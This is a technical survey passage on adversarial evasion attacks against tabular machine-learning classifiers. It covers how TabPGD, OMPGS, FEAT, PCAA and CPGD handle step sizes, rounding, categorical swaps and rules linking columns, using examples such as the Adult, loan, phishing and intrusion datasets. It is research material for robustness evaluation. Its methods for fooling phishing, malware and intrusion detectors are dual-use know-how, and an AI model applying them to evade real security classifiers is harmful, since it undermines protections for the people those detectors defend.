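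The order of clipping to the domain and shrinking to the distance limit matters when that limit is not a box. Biggio and Demontis's *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.c_optimizer_pgd* combines lower and upper bounds with an L1 or L2 distance limit (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes). For example, an attack with an L2 limit of 0.05 on scaled features might try to lower capital gain by 0.04 and raise weekly hours by 0.04 for a person with no capital gain. The combined change has a length of 0.057, which exceeds the limit. If the attack shrinks the change first, both parts fall to 0.035. It then has to cancel the capital gain part because the value cannot go below zero, which leaves only a 0.035 increase in hours. If the attack clips to the domain first, hours still rise by 0.04, which is already within the distance limit. Both results are valid, but shrinking first uses part of the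 limit on a change that cannot happen.

### The numeric steps of TabPGD

TabPGD is the tabular version of PGD in Ben-Tov and colleagues' system. Leaving aside categorical features, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget that satisfies the structure constraints.
2. Compute the gradient *g* of the loss at the current record.
3. Move every ordered feature by *αRᵢ* in the direction that raises the loss: *x′* + *α*(*R* ⊙ sgn(*g*)).
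4. Keep the new values of continuous features, and round integer features.
5. Clip every feature to its domain.
6. Clip every ordered feature to the budget around its original value.
7. Stop if the model misclassifies the record. Otherwise return to the second step, until the iterations run out.

The factor *Rᵢ* in the third step is the main change from ordinary PGD, which moves all inputs by the same amount. If every feature moved by one unit in its original scale, the clerk's age would reach its limit on the third iteration, while his capital gain would need more than 3,300. Multiplying by the range moves each feature by the same share of its allowance, which is 1% per iteration when *α* is *ε*/100.

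For continuous features, this is the same as running ordinary PGD on min-max scaled inputs, because dividing a feature by its range does not change the sign of its gradient. It differs from PGD on standardized inputs, where the step size is the same number of standard deviations for every feature.

Ben-Tov and colleagues credit much of their attack's success to how it handles mixed features, and give the step size as an example. On the phishing dataset, 77.7% of their attack's records both fooled the model and complied with rules mined between columns, although the attack did not use those rules, compared with 3.3% for a tuned version of PGD. The two attacks also differ in how they treat categories and how many features they change, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of step size.

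The researchers ran TabPGD for 100 iterations, which lets a continuous feature travel a total distance of *ε*, measured as a share of its range. That is enough to go from the original value to the edge of the budget, but the attack starts at a random point in a permitted interval that can be 2*ε* wide. A feature that starts at the lower edge can only get back to its original value, even if the gradient points upwards at every step. If the starting points are uniform and the domain does not cut the interval short, about half of the continuous features cannot reach the edge that the gradient points towards. This makes no difference to records that the attack flips early, but it could matter for the ones that resist, which an evaluation will count as robust.

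### Integers and small steps

General-purpose attack software often enforces only numeric bounds. The PGD evasion attack in SecML, a Python library for testing the security of machine learning, accepts a lower and an upper bound but raises an error if the user sets its option for discrete features. TabPGD handles integers, but because its steps are small, its results depend heavily on the rounding rule.

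One step changes the clerk's age by 73/3,000, or 0.024 years. Rounding to the nearest integer after each step turns 39.024 back into 39, so the age is still 39 after a hundred steps. An integer feature changes only if its step is at least about half a unit, which requires a range of at least about 1,500 units. Of the clerk's four numeric features, only capital gain has a range that wide, and it changes by $33 per step.

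Age and hours might not keep their original values, because the attack starts from a random point. If it started at age 41, the age would stay at 41 regardless of the gradient. When the attack runs inside CWL0, the procedure that reduces the number of changed features, TabPGD restarts up to 30 times, so it would only try a few ages at random.

Ben-Tov and colleagues write that TabPGD rounds to the "closest integer", but their pseudocode uses the ceiling, ⌈*x*⌉, which always rounds up. With the ceiling, a small step up from age 39 to 39.024 becomes 40, while an equal step down to 38.976 returns to 39, so age can rise quickly but cannot fall. This may be a misprint, since the usual symbol for the nearest integer, ⌈*x*⌋, differs only in its closing bracket. But rounding to the nearest integer would leave most narrow integer features unchanged, whereas the ceiling would push them only upwards,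 so anyone who wants to reproduce the results needs to check which rule the released code uses.

The attack on the phishing page made the URL one character longer and removed one digit, which is hard to explain by either rounding rule alone. The number of digits in a URL has a range far below 3,000, so each step is less than one unit, and rounding up would cancel every reduction. Rounding to the nearest integer would also do so unless the range exceeded 1,500. The missing digit must have come from the random start, the later stage that repairs violations of rules between columns, or a different rounding rule.

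One such rule would round the step instead of the value, so that an integer feature always moves by at least one unit in the direction of the gradient. This treats increases and decreases equally, but it makes the step for a narrow feature much larger than *α* specifies. One year is 41 times the planned step for age, and one level is 200 times the planned step for education. The attack would reach the edge of the age budget in three iterations and could then only move back and forth between whole years.

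### Keeping a continuous shadow value

Small steps can still add up if the attack keeps a continuous shadow value for each integer feature. At each step, the attack rounds the shadow values for the model's input, computes the gradient at the rounded record, and adds the update to the shadow values. If the loss keeps rising with age, the clerk's shadow age reaches 39.51 after 21 steps, and the model receives an age of 40 for the first time. After 62 steps the shadow age is 40.51, and the model receives 41.

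TabPGD already does something similar for categories by adding up gradients over the iterations, but its pseudocode doesn't do this for integers. The next table compares the rules for an attack that starts at 39 and takes 100 steps, with the gradient always pointing the same way.

| Rounding rule | Final age if loss rises with age | Final age if loss falls with age |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest integer after every step | 39 | 39 |
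| Ceiling after every step | 41.43 | 39 |
| Shadow value, with a rounded copy for the model | 41 | 37 |

A simpler alternative is to treat integer features as continuous during the attack and round them once at the end. Small steps still accumulate, but the model's gradients and predictions are computed on records that cannot exist, such as a person aged 39.7. The final rounding can also undo the attack. Suppose weekly hours start at 40, the prediction flips when they pass 40.3, and the attack stops as soon as it does. Rounding then restores the original 40 hours and the original prediction.

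To make sure the record still fools the model after rounding, the attack can test a rounded copy at every iteration and stop only when that copy succeeds. It could also try several ways of rounding the final record. With three integer features, rounding each one up or down gives only eight candidates to test, but with 20 it gives more than a million.

Attacks that shorten their steps over time are especially sensitive to rounding. CPGD, an earlier attack by Simonetto's group, multiplies the gradient by a step size that starts at *ε*/10. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* describes this step size as shrinking tenfold with each seventh of the run, so it ends at around a ten-millionth of *ε*. Rounding after each of these late steps would cancel any change to an integer unless the gradient were enormous. Its successor, CAPGD, starts at 2*ε* and halves the step size when progress stalls, so its first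 steps are more likely to change an integer after rounding.

### Rounding without leaving the interval

The fractional age in the table appears because the algorithm clips after it rounds. On the third step, the ceiling rule raises the clerk's age to 42. This exceeds the budget, so the last clip reduces it to 41.43, and the pseudocode then tests the record without rounding again. The education code also ends up fractional. A step takes it to 13.005, the ceiling rule raises it to 14, and the clip reduces it to 13.5, halfway between two levels. Read literally, the algorithm can return either fractional value, although its fourth step is meant to prevent this.

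Such a fault can make a model look stronger than it is. *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, for instance, counts invalid records as correctly classified in its experiments. An evaluator who does the same and checks for integers would count an attack that returned an age of 41.43 as a success for the model, even if the model would have misclassified the record with an age of 41.

Rounding after clipping gives an integer, but it may fall outside the interval. In the earlier PGD example, with a limit of 0.05, the attack ended at 44.9 hours. Rounding gives 45, which is five hours above the original, and 5/98 ≈ 0.051 exceeds the limit. At *ε* = 1/30, the education code can land exactly on 13.5. Many numerical libraries round ties to the even neighbour, so they would return 14 and double the permitted change.

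Rounding towards the original value solves this. If *v* is the clipped value and the original *x* is an integer, the attack uses

$$r = x + \operatorname{sgn}(v - x)\,\lfloor |v - x| \rfloor$$

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. The clipped 44.9 becomes 44, and 13.5 becomes 13. The result always lies between *x* and *v*, so it belongs to any interval that contains both of them. It therefore respects the domain, the budget and any one-way rule together, with no need for another check.

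This rule weakens the attack slightly. It turns an age of 40.9 into 40, although 41 is also within the clerk's budget. To keep 41 available, an attack can start by shrinking the interval so that its endpoints are integers, in this case from 36.57–41.43 to 37–41. It then clips to the smaller interval and rounds to the nearest integer. Rounding cannot move a value past an integer endpoint, so the result stays inside the interval and every valid age remains reachable. Both methods have to work in the feature's original units, because rounding a min-max scaled age would turn it into 0 or 1, which stand for 17 and 90.

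An attack can also leave some slack in its budget. The CAPGD attack in TabularBench has a setting, described only as a "margin for epsilon", with a default of 0.05. If this shrinks the limit by 5%, it would protect against tiny numerical errors but not against rounding in general. Rounding an age to the nearest year can change it by up to half a year, about 20% of the clerk's allowance.

### Ranges from data and ranges by definition

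All of these calculations depend on the range, which defines the domain of possible values and, as the factor *Rᵢ*, sets the size of the budget and of every step. Ben-Tov and colleagues derive *Rᵢ* from the feature's support, meaning the values the feature can take, and many programs use the smallest and largest values in the training data.

If someone had typed 400 instead of 40 for one person's weekly hours, the range would grow from 98 to 399, and the limit for everybody would rise from 3.3 hours to 13.3. The domain would also allow 300-hour weeks. A copy of the data without the largest capital gains might have a maximum of $40,000, which would lower the limit for that feature from $3,333 to $1,333 with no change in what an attacker can do. The maxima in Adult, 99,999 for capital gains and 99 for weekly hours, are the largest numbers that fit into five and two digits, so they may reflect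 field widths in the original file more than anyone's income or working week.

Some features have bounds by definition. A proportion lies between 0 and 1, and the education code has 16 levels whatever the sample contains. These bounds stay the same when someone adds or deletes a record, but they can be loose. If the range for weekly hours ran from 1 to 168, the number of hours in a week, the clerk could change his answer by five hours at *ε* = 1/30, compared with three under the observed range. Other features, such as age, have no exact upper bound.

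Basing a budget on quantiles limits the influence of outliers. Robust Intelligence's *RIME Adversarial*, the documentation of a commercial testing tool, describes one budget based on the distance between a feature's minimum and maximum, and another based on a quantile range around the median. One mistyped value would not change the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, for example. But in the Adult dataset, so many people report a capital gain of 0 that both percentiles are 0, so a budget proportional to the distance between them would forbid any change to that feature.

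Setting the domain and setting the budget are separate tasks, so an evaluator can take the domain from the feature's definition and base the budget on a different measure, such as a quantile range. For capital gain, a fixed dollar budget may be easier to justify than one based on any statistic of the column.

An observed domain causes a further problem when a new record falls outside it. Suppose the model receives a record for a 93-year-old, but nobody in the training data was older than 90. At *ε* = 1/30, the budget covers ages from 90.57 to 95.43, so no age satisfies both limits, and even the unaltered record is outside the domain. TabPGD clips to the domain and then to the budget, which would give 90 and then 90.57, a fractional age outside the domain. The opposite order would end at 90, which is outside the budget. Extending the domain to include each record's original value prevents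 this, because both intervals then contain that value.

The attacker may also know less about the range than the evaluator does. Simonetto and colleagues consider attackers who have only part of the training set, such as 10%, but assume that anyone with access to the dataset knows each feature's type and bounds. An attacker who had to estimate the bounds from that 10% would probably miss some rare extremes. The attack would then search narrower intervals than the system accepts, and some records that it failed to flip might still be vulnerable to an attacker with more accurate bounds.

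## Changing a category with gradients

An attacker can change an age by a small amount, but can change an occupation only by replacing it with another category. The attacker can use gradients to predict which replacement will do the most damage, because a network with one-hot inputs has a derivative for every entry, including those for categories the record does not belong to.

### What the gradient estimates

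Written as a vector *v*, a swap from category *a* to category *b* has −1 in place *a*, 1 in place *b* and 0 elsewhere. If the loss were a straight line between the two records, the swap would change it by the product of the gradient and *v*:

$$L(x+v) - L(x) \approx \nabla_x L \cdot v = g_b - g_a$$

where *g* is the gradient at the current record. The method comes from attacks on text. *HotFlip* (2017) used it to choose which character in a sentence to replace, and *OutFlip* (2021) writes out the same vector for swaps of whole words.

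Suppose the gradient for the clerk from the Adult dataset is 0.2 at Adm-clerical, 0.7 at Sales and 0.4 at Craft-repair. Changing the occupation to Sales would then raise the loss by an estimated 0.5, and changing it to Craft-repair by an estimated 0.2. These estimates depend only on the differences between entries, so adding 10 to every entry would not change them. Ordinary PGD discards these differences because it keeps only the sign of each entry. All three entries are positive here, so PGD would raise the values for the clerk's current occupation and both alternatives by the same amount.

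*White-to-Black* (2019) points out that one forward and one backward pass through the network give the estimates for every possible swap. Without the gradient, an attacker would need a forward pass for each swap, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes. How much computation this saves depends on the table. Adult's eight categorical features have 99 categories in total, so a record has only 91 possible single swaps, which a computer can test in one batch. But the same features allow about 31 million combinations of categories, too many to test for each record.

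### When the estimate misleads

The straight-line assumption is reasonable for a small change to a pixel, but a swap covers the whole distance from one category to another. Let *t* measure the move from Adm-clerical (*t* = 0) to Sales (*t* = 1), and suppose the loss changes by 0.5*t* − 0.8*t*². The slope at the start is 0.5, so the estimate for the full swap is an increase of 0.5, but the swap lowers the loss by 0.3. For a step of 0.05, the estimate is 0.025, close to the true change of 0.023.

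Saturation causes a different error. If a two-class model's log-odds for the correct class are 10, it assigns that class a probability of 99.995%, and the loss is almost flat. A swap that lowered the log-odds by 12 would flip the prediction and raise the loss from nearly 0 to 2.13, but the gradient-based estimate of the increase is only 0.0005. This error matters less if an attack only ranks the swaps, because the flat loss shrinks all the gradients by the same factor. Ranking doesn't help with an inactive hidden unit. A unit that outputs max(0, 3*x*_b − 1) has a gradient of zero when category *b* is off, but switching *b* on raises its output from 0 to 2.

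Adding the estimates for several features also gives the wrong total when the features interact. Changing only the clerk's occupation or only his marital status might raise the loss by 0.1, while changing both might raise it by 0.9. *HotFlip* uses a beam search to find combinations, keeping several of the best partial combinations and trying to extend each one. The number of forward and backward passes grows with the number of changes multiplied by the number of combinations kept.

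*Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough measure of how much accuracy an attack loses when it relies on gradients. The team attacked a classifier of network-intrusion reports in which each record has 20 features with 1,103 possible values each. An attack limited to changing one feature succeeded on 66.1% of records when it chose the feature by testing actual changes in the loss, and on 41.5% when it chose by the size of the gradient. Using the gradient cut the average running time from over 35 seconds to about two.

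The size of the gradient is not quite the same as *g*_b − *g*_a, which may explain part of the gap. If every entry of a feature has a gradient of 5, the feature looks very influential, even though the estimate for every swap is zero. Ranking features by their best available swap would avoid this mistake without extra computation.

### TabPGD's running total

TabPGD, the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, does not rely on the gradient from a single iteration. For every category *j*, it keeps a total *G*_j that starts at zero, and at each iteration it updates a categorical feature as follows:

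1. Compute the gradient *g* of the loss at the current record.
2. Add each entry to the total for its category: *G*_j ← *G*_j + *g*_j.
3. Choose the category with the largest total.
4. Write a 1 in that category's place and a 0 in all the others.

The record therefore has exactly one active category whenever the attack tests it on the model. The attack chooses the category with the largest total, which also has the largest average since the attack began.

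The table shows three iterations for a feature with categories A, B and C, starting at A. It compares the running total with a rule that uses only the latest gradient.

| Iteration | Gradient for A, B, C | Choice from latest gradient | Running total for A, B, C | Choice from total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.6, 0.1 | B | 0, 0.6, 0.1 | B |
| 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.3 | C | 0, 0.7, 0.4 | B |
| 3 | 0, 0.4, 0.2 | B | 0, 1.1, 0.6 | B |

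The example uses the same gradients for both rules. In a real attack, the third gradients would differ, because by then one record would have category C and the other would still have B.

Staying with B can help the rest of the attack, because the best direction for weekly hours may depend on the occupation. If the occupation keeps changing, the numeric steps can cancel each other out. But staying with B also leaves C untested at the second iteration. TabPGD stops as soon as any record fools the model, so if C would have flipped the prediction, accumulation missed a chance to finish the attack there.

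Under this rule, a feature changes category whenever another category's total exceeds the current one's, however small the difference, and the standardized L-infinity budget doesn't limit these changes. All seven categorical features that Ben-Tov and colleagues count in Adult could change in the first iteration, although each estimate assumes that the other six stay the same. CWL0, the procedure that freezes unhelpful features, then has to remove the unnecessary swaps. It scores each swap by the same difference, *g*_b − *g*_a, but measures it at the altered record.

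### When old gradients hold the attack back

A running total gives the first iteration's gradient as much weight as the latest one, even if the numeric features have since moved a long way. Suppose the gradient is (0, 0.6, 0.1) for the first 30 iterations, while the clerk's weekly hours are rising. B gains 0.5 on C each time, for a lead of 15. The longer hours then change how the model responds to the category, and the gradient becomes (0, 0.1, 0.3) for the remaining 70 iterations. C gains 0.2 on B each time, for a total of 14, so B is still ahead by 1 when the attack reaches its limit of 100 iterations.

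If the model misclassifies the record with C but not with B, the attack fails and the evaluation counts the record as robust. A rule that used only the latest gradient would have switched at iteration 31.

Discounting old gradients would shorten the delay. If the attack multiplied the old totals by 0.9 before adding each new gradient, B's lead would never exceed 5, and C would overtake B 12 iterations after the gradient changed. Cross-entropy, the loss that TabPGD uses, also helps somewhat, because its gradients tend to grow as the model assigns less probability to the correct class. Later gradients then add more to the total, but they may not add enough if the early ones were already large.

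None of the experiments described here, including those by Ben-Tov and colleagues, tested accumulation separately. TabPGD fooled an ordinary neural network on 99.8% of phishing records, 86.6% of Adult records and 77.1% of records from a bank's marketing campaign. Plain PGD reached 100% on all three datasets, but it did not have to produce valid categories. These results show that an attack can keep its one-hot vectors valid and still succeed often. They don't show how much accumulation contributed, because TabPGD also has its own step sizes, rounding and limits, and some of its successes may not have depended on changing a category.

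To isolate the effect, someone would have to run TabPGD from the same starting points with three versions of the third step, one using the full total, one a discounted total and one only the latest gradient. The test would need records with interacting features, because the three versions would usually choose the same category if the gradients always favoured it.

### Learned embeddings

TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, uses learned embeddings instead of one-hot inputs. To attack it, Ben-Tov and colleagues adapted a method that Kreuk and colleagues had used against malware detectors. The attack treats the current category's embedding *e*_a as a set of continuous features and moves it by *ηd*, where *d* is a direction that raises the loss and *η* is the step size. It then selects the category whose embedding is nearest to *e*_a + *ηd*.

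Expanding the squared distance shows what this rule prefers. The nearest category is the one that maximizes

$$\eta\, d \cdot (e_j - e_a) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert e_j - e_a \rVert^2$$

When *d* is the gradient, the first term is *η* times the straight-line estimate for a swap to *j*, and the second penalises distance in the embedding space. A small step therefore leaves the category unchanged, a moderate step tends to change it to a nearby one, and a very large step changes it to the one with the highest straight-line estimate.

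Suppose A, B and C have embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 2), the current category is A, and the gradient is (0.5, 0.5). The estimated increase in loss is 0.5 for B and 2 for C. With a step size of 0.9, the new point is (0.45, 0.45), which is still nearest to A. A step size of 2 gives (1, 1), which is nearest to B. The attack selects C only when the step size exceeds 2.33.

Rounding an integer after every small step causes a similar problem. Ben-Tov and colleagues dealt with it by searching for the step size that gave the highest attack success. Together with CWL0, this version fooled TabNet on 82.0% of Adult records, 83.7% of phishing records and 52.5% of bank records. The one-hot version fooled the ordinary network on 87.5%, 94.0% and 78.1%, respectively. Both the model and the attack method changed, so either could explain the difference.

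An attack on embeddings could instead add up the gradients for each category exactly as TabPGD does, without a distance penalty. This is possible because looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table, so the gradient for category *j* is the dot product of the embedding gradient and *e*_j. Whether the penalty helps depends on the model, because the linear estimate is more reliable for a nearby embedding, but the most damaging category may be far away.

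### Using gradients to narrow a search

An attack can use the gradient to shortlist categories and then test actual records, instead of letting the gradient make the final choice. The basic method without gradients, forward stepwise greedy search, tries every category of every unchanged feature in each round and keeps the best. It also tries each candidate with every subset of the earlier changes, in case one of those has become unnecessary. With *N* features, *M* categories per feature and *t* earlier changes, a round requires (*N* − *t*) × *M* × 2ᵗ evaluations. On the intrusion reports, the first round would take 22,060 evaluations.

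OMPGS, by Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, narrows the search with a ranking borrowed from orthogonal matching pursuit, a method that builds a solution by adding one promising component at a time. It works in four steps:

1. Treat the one-hot entries as continuous and compute their gradients.
2. Keep the *L* features with the largest gradients.
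3. Test each of them together with the subsets of the changes already made.
4. Keep the best change and repeat until the attack succeeds or uses up its budget.

Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* that the number of evaluations in a round falls to *L* × 2ᵗ, which still doubles with each change. If *L* is 10, the first round needs 10 evaluations and the sixth needs 320.

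Greedy search has a guarantee if the attack's objective is submodular, meaning that a change never adds more to the objective after other changes have been made. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that this holds for some text classifiers, so a greedy attack on them achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible value of the objective. The attack's success rate can still be lower than 63%, because even the best possible value may not flip the prediction. The clerk's occupation and marital status violate the condition, since the second swap adds 0.1 on its own but 0.8 after the first. Wang and colleagues use a weaker version of submodularity to study which classifiers an attacker can defeat.

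An attacker without gradients can search in two stages. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) first masks each feature to find the ones that matter most to the prediction, then looks for replacement values for them. In the journal version, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020) report that changing five characters this way reduced a text classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing.

### FEAT's bandit search

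Bao and colleagues' attack, FEAT, uses the same gradient ranking as OMPGS but avoids testing all the subsets. It treats each shortlisted feature as one arm of a multi-armed bandit, a problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The reward for changing a feature is the highest probability of any wrong class after the change, minus the original probability of the correct class, plus 1 to keep it from being negative.

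1. Rank the features by gradient and keep the top *L*.
2. Try a change to each one and record its payout.
3. Change the feature with the highest score, which is its average payout plus a bonus that is larger for features with variable payouts or few trials.
4. Repeat the third step for a number of rounds equal to about a third of the budget, then compute a new ranking.

Each ranking takes *L* × *M* evaluations and the bandit rounds add a few more, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rankings instead of doubling.

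FEAT's experiments are better evidence for the method than its theoretical guarantee. The guarantee is an upper bound on regret, the total payout lost by not always choosing the best feature on the shortlist. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but its constants are large. With a budget of six changes, the bandit runs for only two rounds before the next ranking. The bound's first term is then at least 11 for each inferior feature, although the total loss cannot exceed 4 because payouts lie between 0 and 2. The bound also assumes that a feature's payouts keep the same distribution while the record changes. Bao and colleagues observed that this was approximately true within a few rounds, but did not prove it.

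In those experiments, FEAT had the highest or joint-highest success rate on all four datasets: restaurant reviews, intrusion reports, malware signatures and medical records. On the malware data, with up to 14 changes allowed, it succeeded on 91% of records in an average of 2.9 seconds. OMPGS succeeded on 80% and took six minutes.

Replacing FEAT's gradient-ranked shortlist with a random one is a fairly clean test of the ranking. Success fell from 92% to 74% on the intrusion reports, by 7 percentage points on the reviews and by 4 on the malware data. It did not fall on the medical records.

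Running time is a safer comparison than query counts. Bao and colleagues report an average of 111 queries for FEAT on the intrusion reports, but testing every value of even one feature would take more than 1,000. Either they counted a batch of tests as one query or the attack did not test every value.

### Optimizing probabilities of categories

Xu and colleagues' method, PCAA, makes the problem continuous by searching for a probability distribution over records. Each feature *i* has a probability *π*_ij for each category *j*, and the attack adjusts these probabilities to raise the expected loss. Drawing a category at random gives no usable gradient, so during the search PCAA replaces each draw with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax:

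$$x'_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_{ij} + u_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k} \exp\big((\log \pi_{ik} + u_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Here the *u*_j are random noise, and a lower temperature *τ* brings the result closer to a one-hot vector. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Draw several of these approximate records and average their gradients with respect to the probabilities.
2. Move the probabilities in the direction that raises the expected loss, with a penalty for changing too many features.
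3. Repeat for a fixed number of iterations.
4. Draw 100 actual records from the final distribution and keep any that fool the model within the budget.

PCAA and TabPGD both use averaging to make the choice of category steadier, but PCAA averages over records that are likely under the current distribution rather than over points from earlier steps.

The penalty uses the cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that a feature keeps its original category. The expected number of changes is the sum of 1 − *p* over the features, and −ln *p* is never smaller than 1 − *p*. Limiting the total cross-entropy therefore also limits the expected number of changes, but more strictly than necessary. If *p* is 0.1, for example, the feature adds 0.9 to the expected number and 2.3 to the penalty. Xu and colleagues tried several limits for each record and counted the attack as successful if any draw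 worked.

The number of passes PCAA needs depends on the number of draws and iterations, not on the number of categories or allowed changes, although a longer one-hot vector makes each pass slower. PCAA is not guaranteed to find the best distribution, but a comparison with exhaustive searches of shortlisted features suggests that it comes close. On the intrusion reports, with two changes allowed, the best of these searches succeeded on 81.2% of records in 2,028 seconds, while PCAA succeeded on 80.5% in 14 seconds. With three changes allowed, exhaustive search took over ten hours.

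Bao's and Xu's groups both attacked the intrusion reports, changing at most five features. They ran separate experiments, so the times and success rates can be compared only within each experiment.

| Experiment | Method | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Greedy search without gradients | 80% | 136 s |
| Bao and colleagues | OMPGS | 77% | 2.0 s |
| Bao and colleagues | FEAT | 92% | 0.3 s |
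| Xu and colleagues | Greedy search, features chosen by loss | 91.2% | 43.2 s |
| Xu and colleagues | Greedy search, features chosen by gradient | 82.4% | 4.6 s |
| Xu and colleagues | PCAA | 96.6% | 14.6 s |

PCAA's advantage is smaller when the features have few categories. On a dataset of gene sequences with five categories per feature, PCAA succeeded on 92.9% of records in 3 seconds, while exhaustive search succeeded on 92.6% in about 8 seconds.

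None of the datasets in these two studies mixes categories with numeric features such as age or income. An attack on Adult, which has both, would have to combine one of the methods with numeric steps, and every numeric step can change which category is best for the attack. TabPGD was designed for mixed features, but neither study included it.

### Relaxing the entries and rounding at the end

The simplest alternative is to let the one-hot entries take fractional values, run an ordinary gradient attack, and round at the end. If the attack keeps the entries non-negative and summing to 1, rounding by selecting the largest entry always gives a valid category. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass regardless of the number of categories, about the same computation as PGD.

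Rounding guarantees only that the record is valid. Suppose an attack on the clerk ends with 0.40 for Sales, 0.35 for Craft-repair and 0.25 for Adm-clerical, and the model misclassifies this mixture. Rounding changes his occupation to Sales, and the model may classify that record correctly. For logistic regression, the loss is highest at a single category, so a mixture is never the worst case. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, because its training data contains no mixtures of occupations and its output for a mixture may differ from its output for any real occupation. Testing a rounded copy at every iteration prevents false successes, just as it does for integers.

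Attacks on text face the same problem with word vectors. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) reports that attack methods designed for images would have produced nonsense on their own, so researchers replaced the altered vectors with those of the nearest meaningful words.

Without the repair, an attack can produce values far above 1 as well as fractions. Silva and colleagues attacked 1,000 records of network traffic with HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that estimates its direction from the model's outputs. The unconstrained version produced values as high as 247,739 in the one-hot columns for the connection's state. The constrained version kept one active state per record, and the repair added little to the running time. It still changed the categories substantially, reducing the number of records in the state RST from 371 to 257.

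These results show that keeping the encoding valid takes little extra work, but they don't establish how often rounding undoes a successful attack. To measure that, an evaluator would need to report the success rate immediately before and after rounding.

### Features with many or rare categories

A single backward pass can score a thousand categories as easily as ten, but choosing the best of a thousand estimates makes errors more likely. Suppose no swap has any real effect and the estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest estimate will be about 0.17 on average with 13 alternatives and about 0.33 with 1,102, so the useless category the attack selects will look more effective when there are more alternatives.

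Testing the ten highest-ranked categories with forward passes would catch most such mistakes with about 1% of the computation needed to test them all. Accumulating gradients may also help, but only with errors that vary between iterations, and errors caused by curvature can recur in every iteration.

Rare categories cause an additional problem when the one-hot columns have been standardized. Switching category *j* on then changes its input by 1/*σ*_j, where *σ*_j is the column's standard deviation, so the correct estimate for a swap is

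$$\frac{g_b}{\sigma_b} - \frac{g_a}{\sigma_a}$$

Suppose the gradient is 0.3 for a category with 20% of the records and 0.1 for one with 1%. Dividing each gradient by the category's standard deviation, 0.4 for the first and about 0.1 for the second, gives an estimated increase in loss of 0.75 from switching on the common category and 1.0 from switching on the rare one. An attack that compared the raw gradients would choose the common category, although the rare one has the larger estimated effect.

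The network also learns little about rare categories. If only 30 of 30,000 training records belong to a category, its weights or embedding may remain close to their random starting values. A swap to that category can still fool this particular network, and an attacker with white-box access would find it. A surrogate trained from a different random start may respond to the same category quite differently, so such swaps will probably transfer less reliably in black-box attacks. With nearest-embedding updates, the attack may even select a rare category just because of where its vector was initialized.

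### The false order of integer codes

If a model receives occupation as an integer code, the gradient is a single number that shows only whether to move up or down the list. In the UCI repository's order, the clerk's occupation, Adm-clerical, is ninth, between Machine-op-inspct and Farming-fishing. A limit of a tenth of the range allows a move of 1.3 places, so an attacker can change his occupation only to one of those two. Sales, five places away, is out of reach. In alphabetical order, Adm-clerical comes first and can change only to Armed-Forces. The same limit therefore permits different attacks depending on how the list is sorted.

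Because of the order, even an attack with no limit can miss the best swap. If the loss falls when the code goes from 9 to 8 but rises sharply at 4, the code for Sales, the gradient at 9 may point away from Sales. For a feature with an arbitrary code, the attack should test each category individually, or use a surrogate with one-hot inputs to find candidates to test on the real model.

Some software does not allow categories to be treated as numbers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), CatBoost, a library for decision-tree models, rejected the decimal values that several perturbations had written into its categorical columns. The study therefore has no accuracy figures for CatBoost under those perturbations, and the missing figures do not indicate whether the model would have withstood valid changes of category.

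A category's numeric code can carry more information than its position in a list. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) converts categories to decimal values so that one gradient-based perturbation can cover every feature. An attack that has to produce a real record must still end on a value that represents an actual category.

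## Keeping the rules that link columns

An attack can keep every feature within its domain and still produce an impossible record. LCLD, a dataset of about 1.2 million loans from the platform Lending Club, is used to train models that predict whether a borrower will repay. Suppose, for example, that an attack changes the loan term and the number of open accounts in one borrower's record.

| Feature | Original | Altered |
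|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Monthly interest rate | 1% | 1% |
| Term | 36 months | 60 months |
| Monthly installment | $332.14 | $332.14 |
| Open accounts | 8 | 12 |
| Total accounts | 10 | 10 |

Both new values are valid on their own, since loans in the dataset run for 36 or 60 months and 12 is a plausible number of open accounts. But the installment *I* depends on the amount *A*, the monthly rate *R* and the term *T*. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the formula:

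$$I = \frac{A R (1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

At 1% monthly interest, repaying $10,000 takes $332.14 a month over 36 months but $222.44 over 60, so the altered installment is wrong. The borrower also now has more open accounts than total accounts. Clipping and rounding miss both errors because they treat each column separately.

### Penalties for broken rules

Simonetto and colleagues extended PGD to handle such rules. Their method, constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD), turns each rule into a penalty that is zero if the record satisfies the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation.

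| Rule | Penalty | Altered loan |
|---|---|---|
| Installment equals the formula | Absolute difference between the two sides | 109.70 |
| Open accounts do not exceed total accounts | The excess, or 0 if there is none | 2 |
| Term is 36 or 60 | Distance to the nearer of the two | 0 |

If a record has to satisfy several rules, CPGD adds their penalties. If it has to satisfy only one of several, as with the two permitted terms, the smallest penalty counts. The attack then looks for a record *x′* within the budget that maximizes

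$$L(x', y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x')$$

where *L* is the model's loss. The gradient of this expression also shows how to repair the record. For the altered loan, it favours closing accounts or raising the total until the rule holds, after which that penalty is flat and has no further effect.

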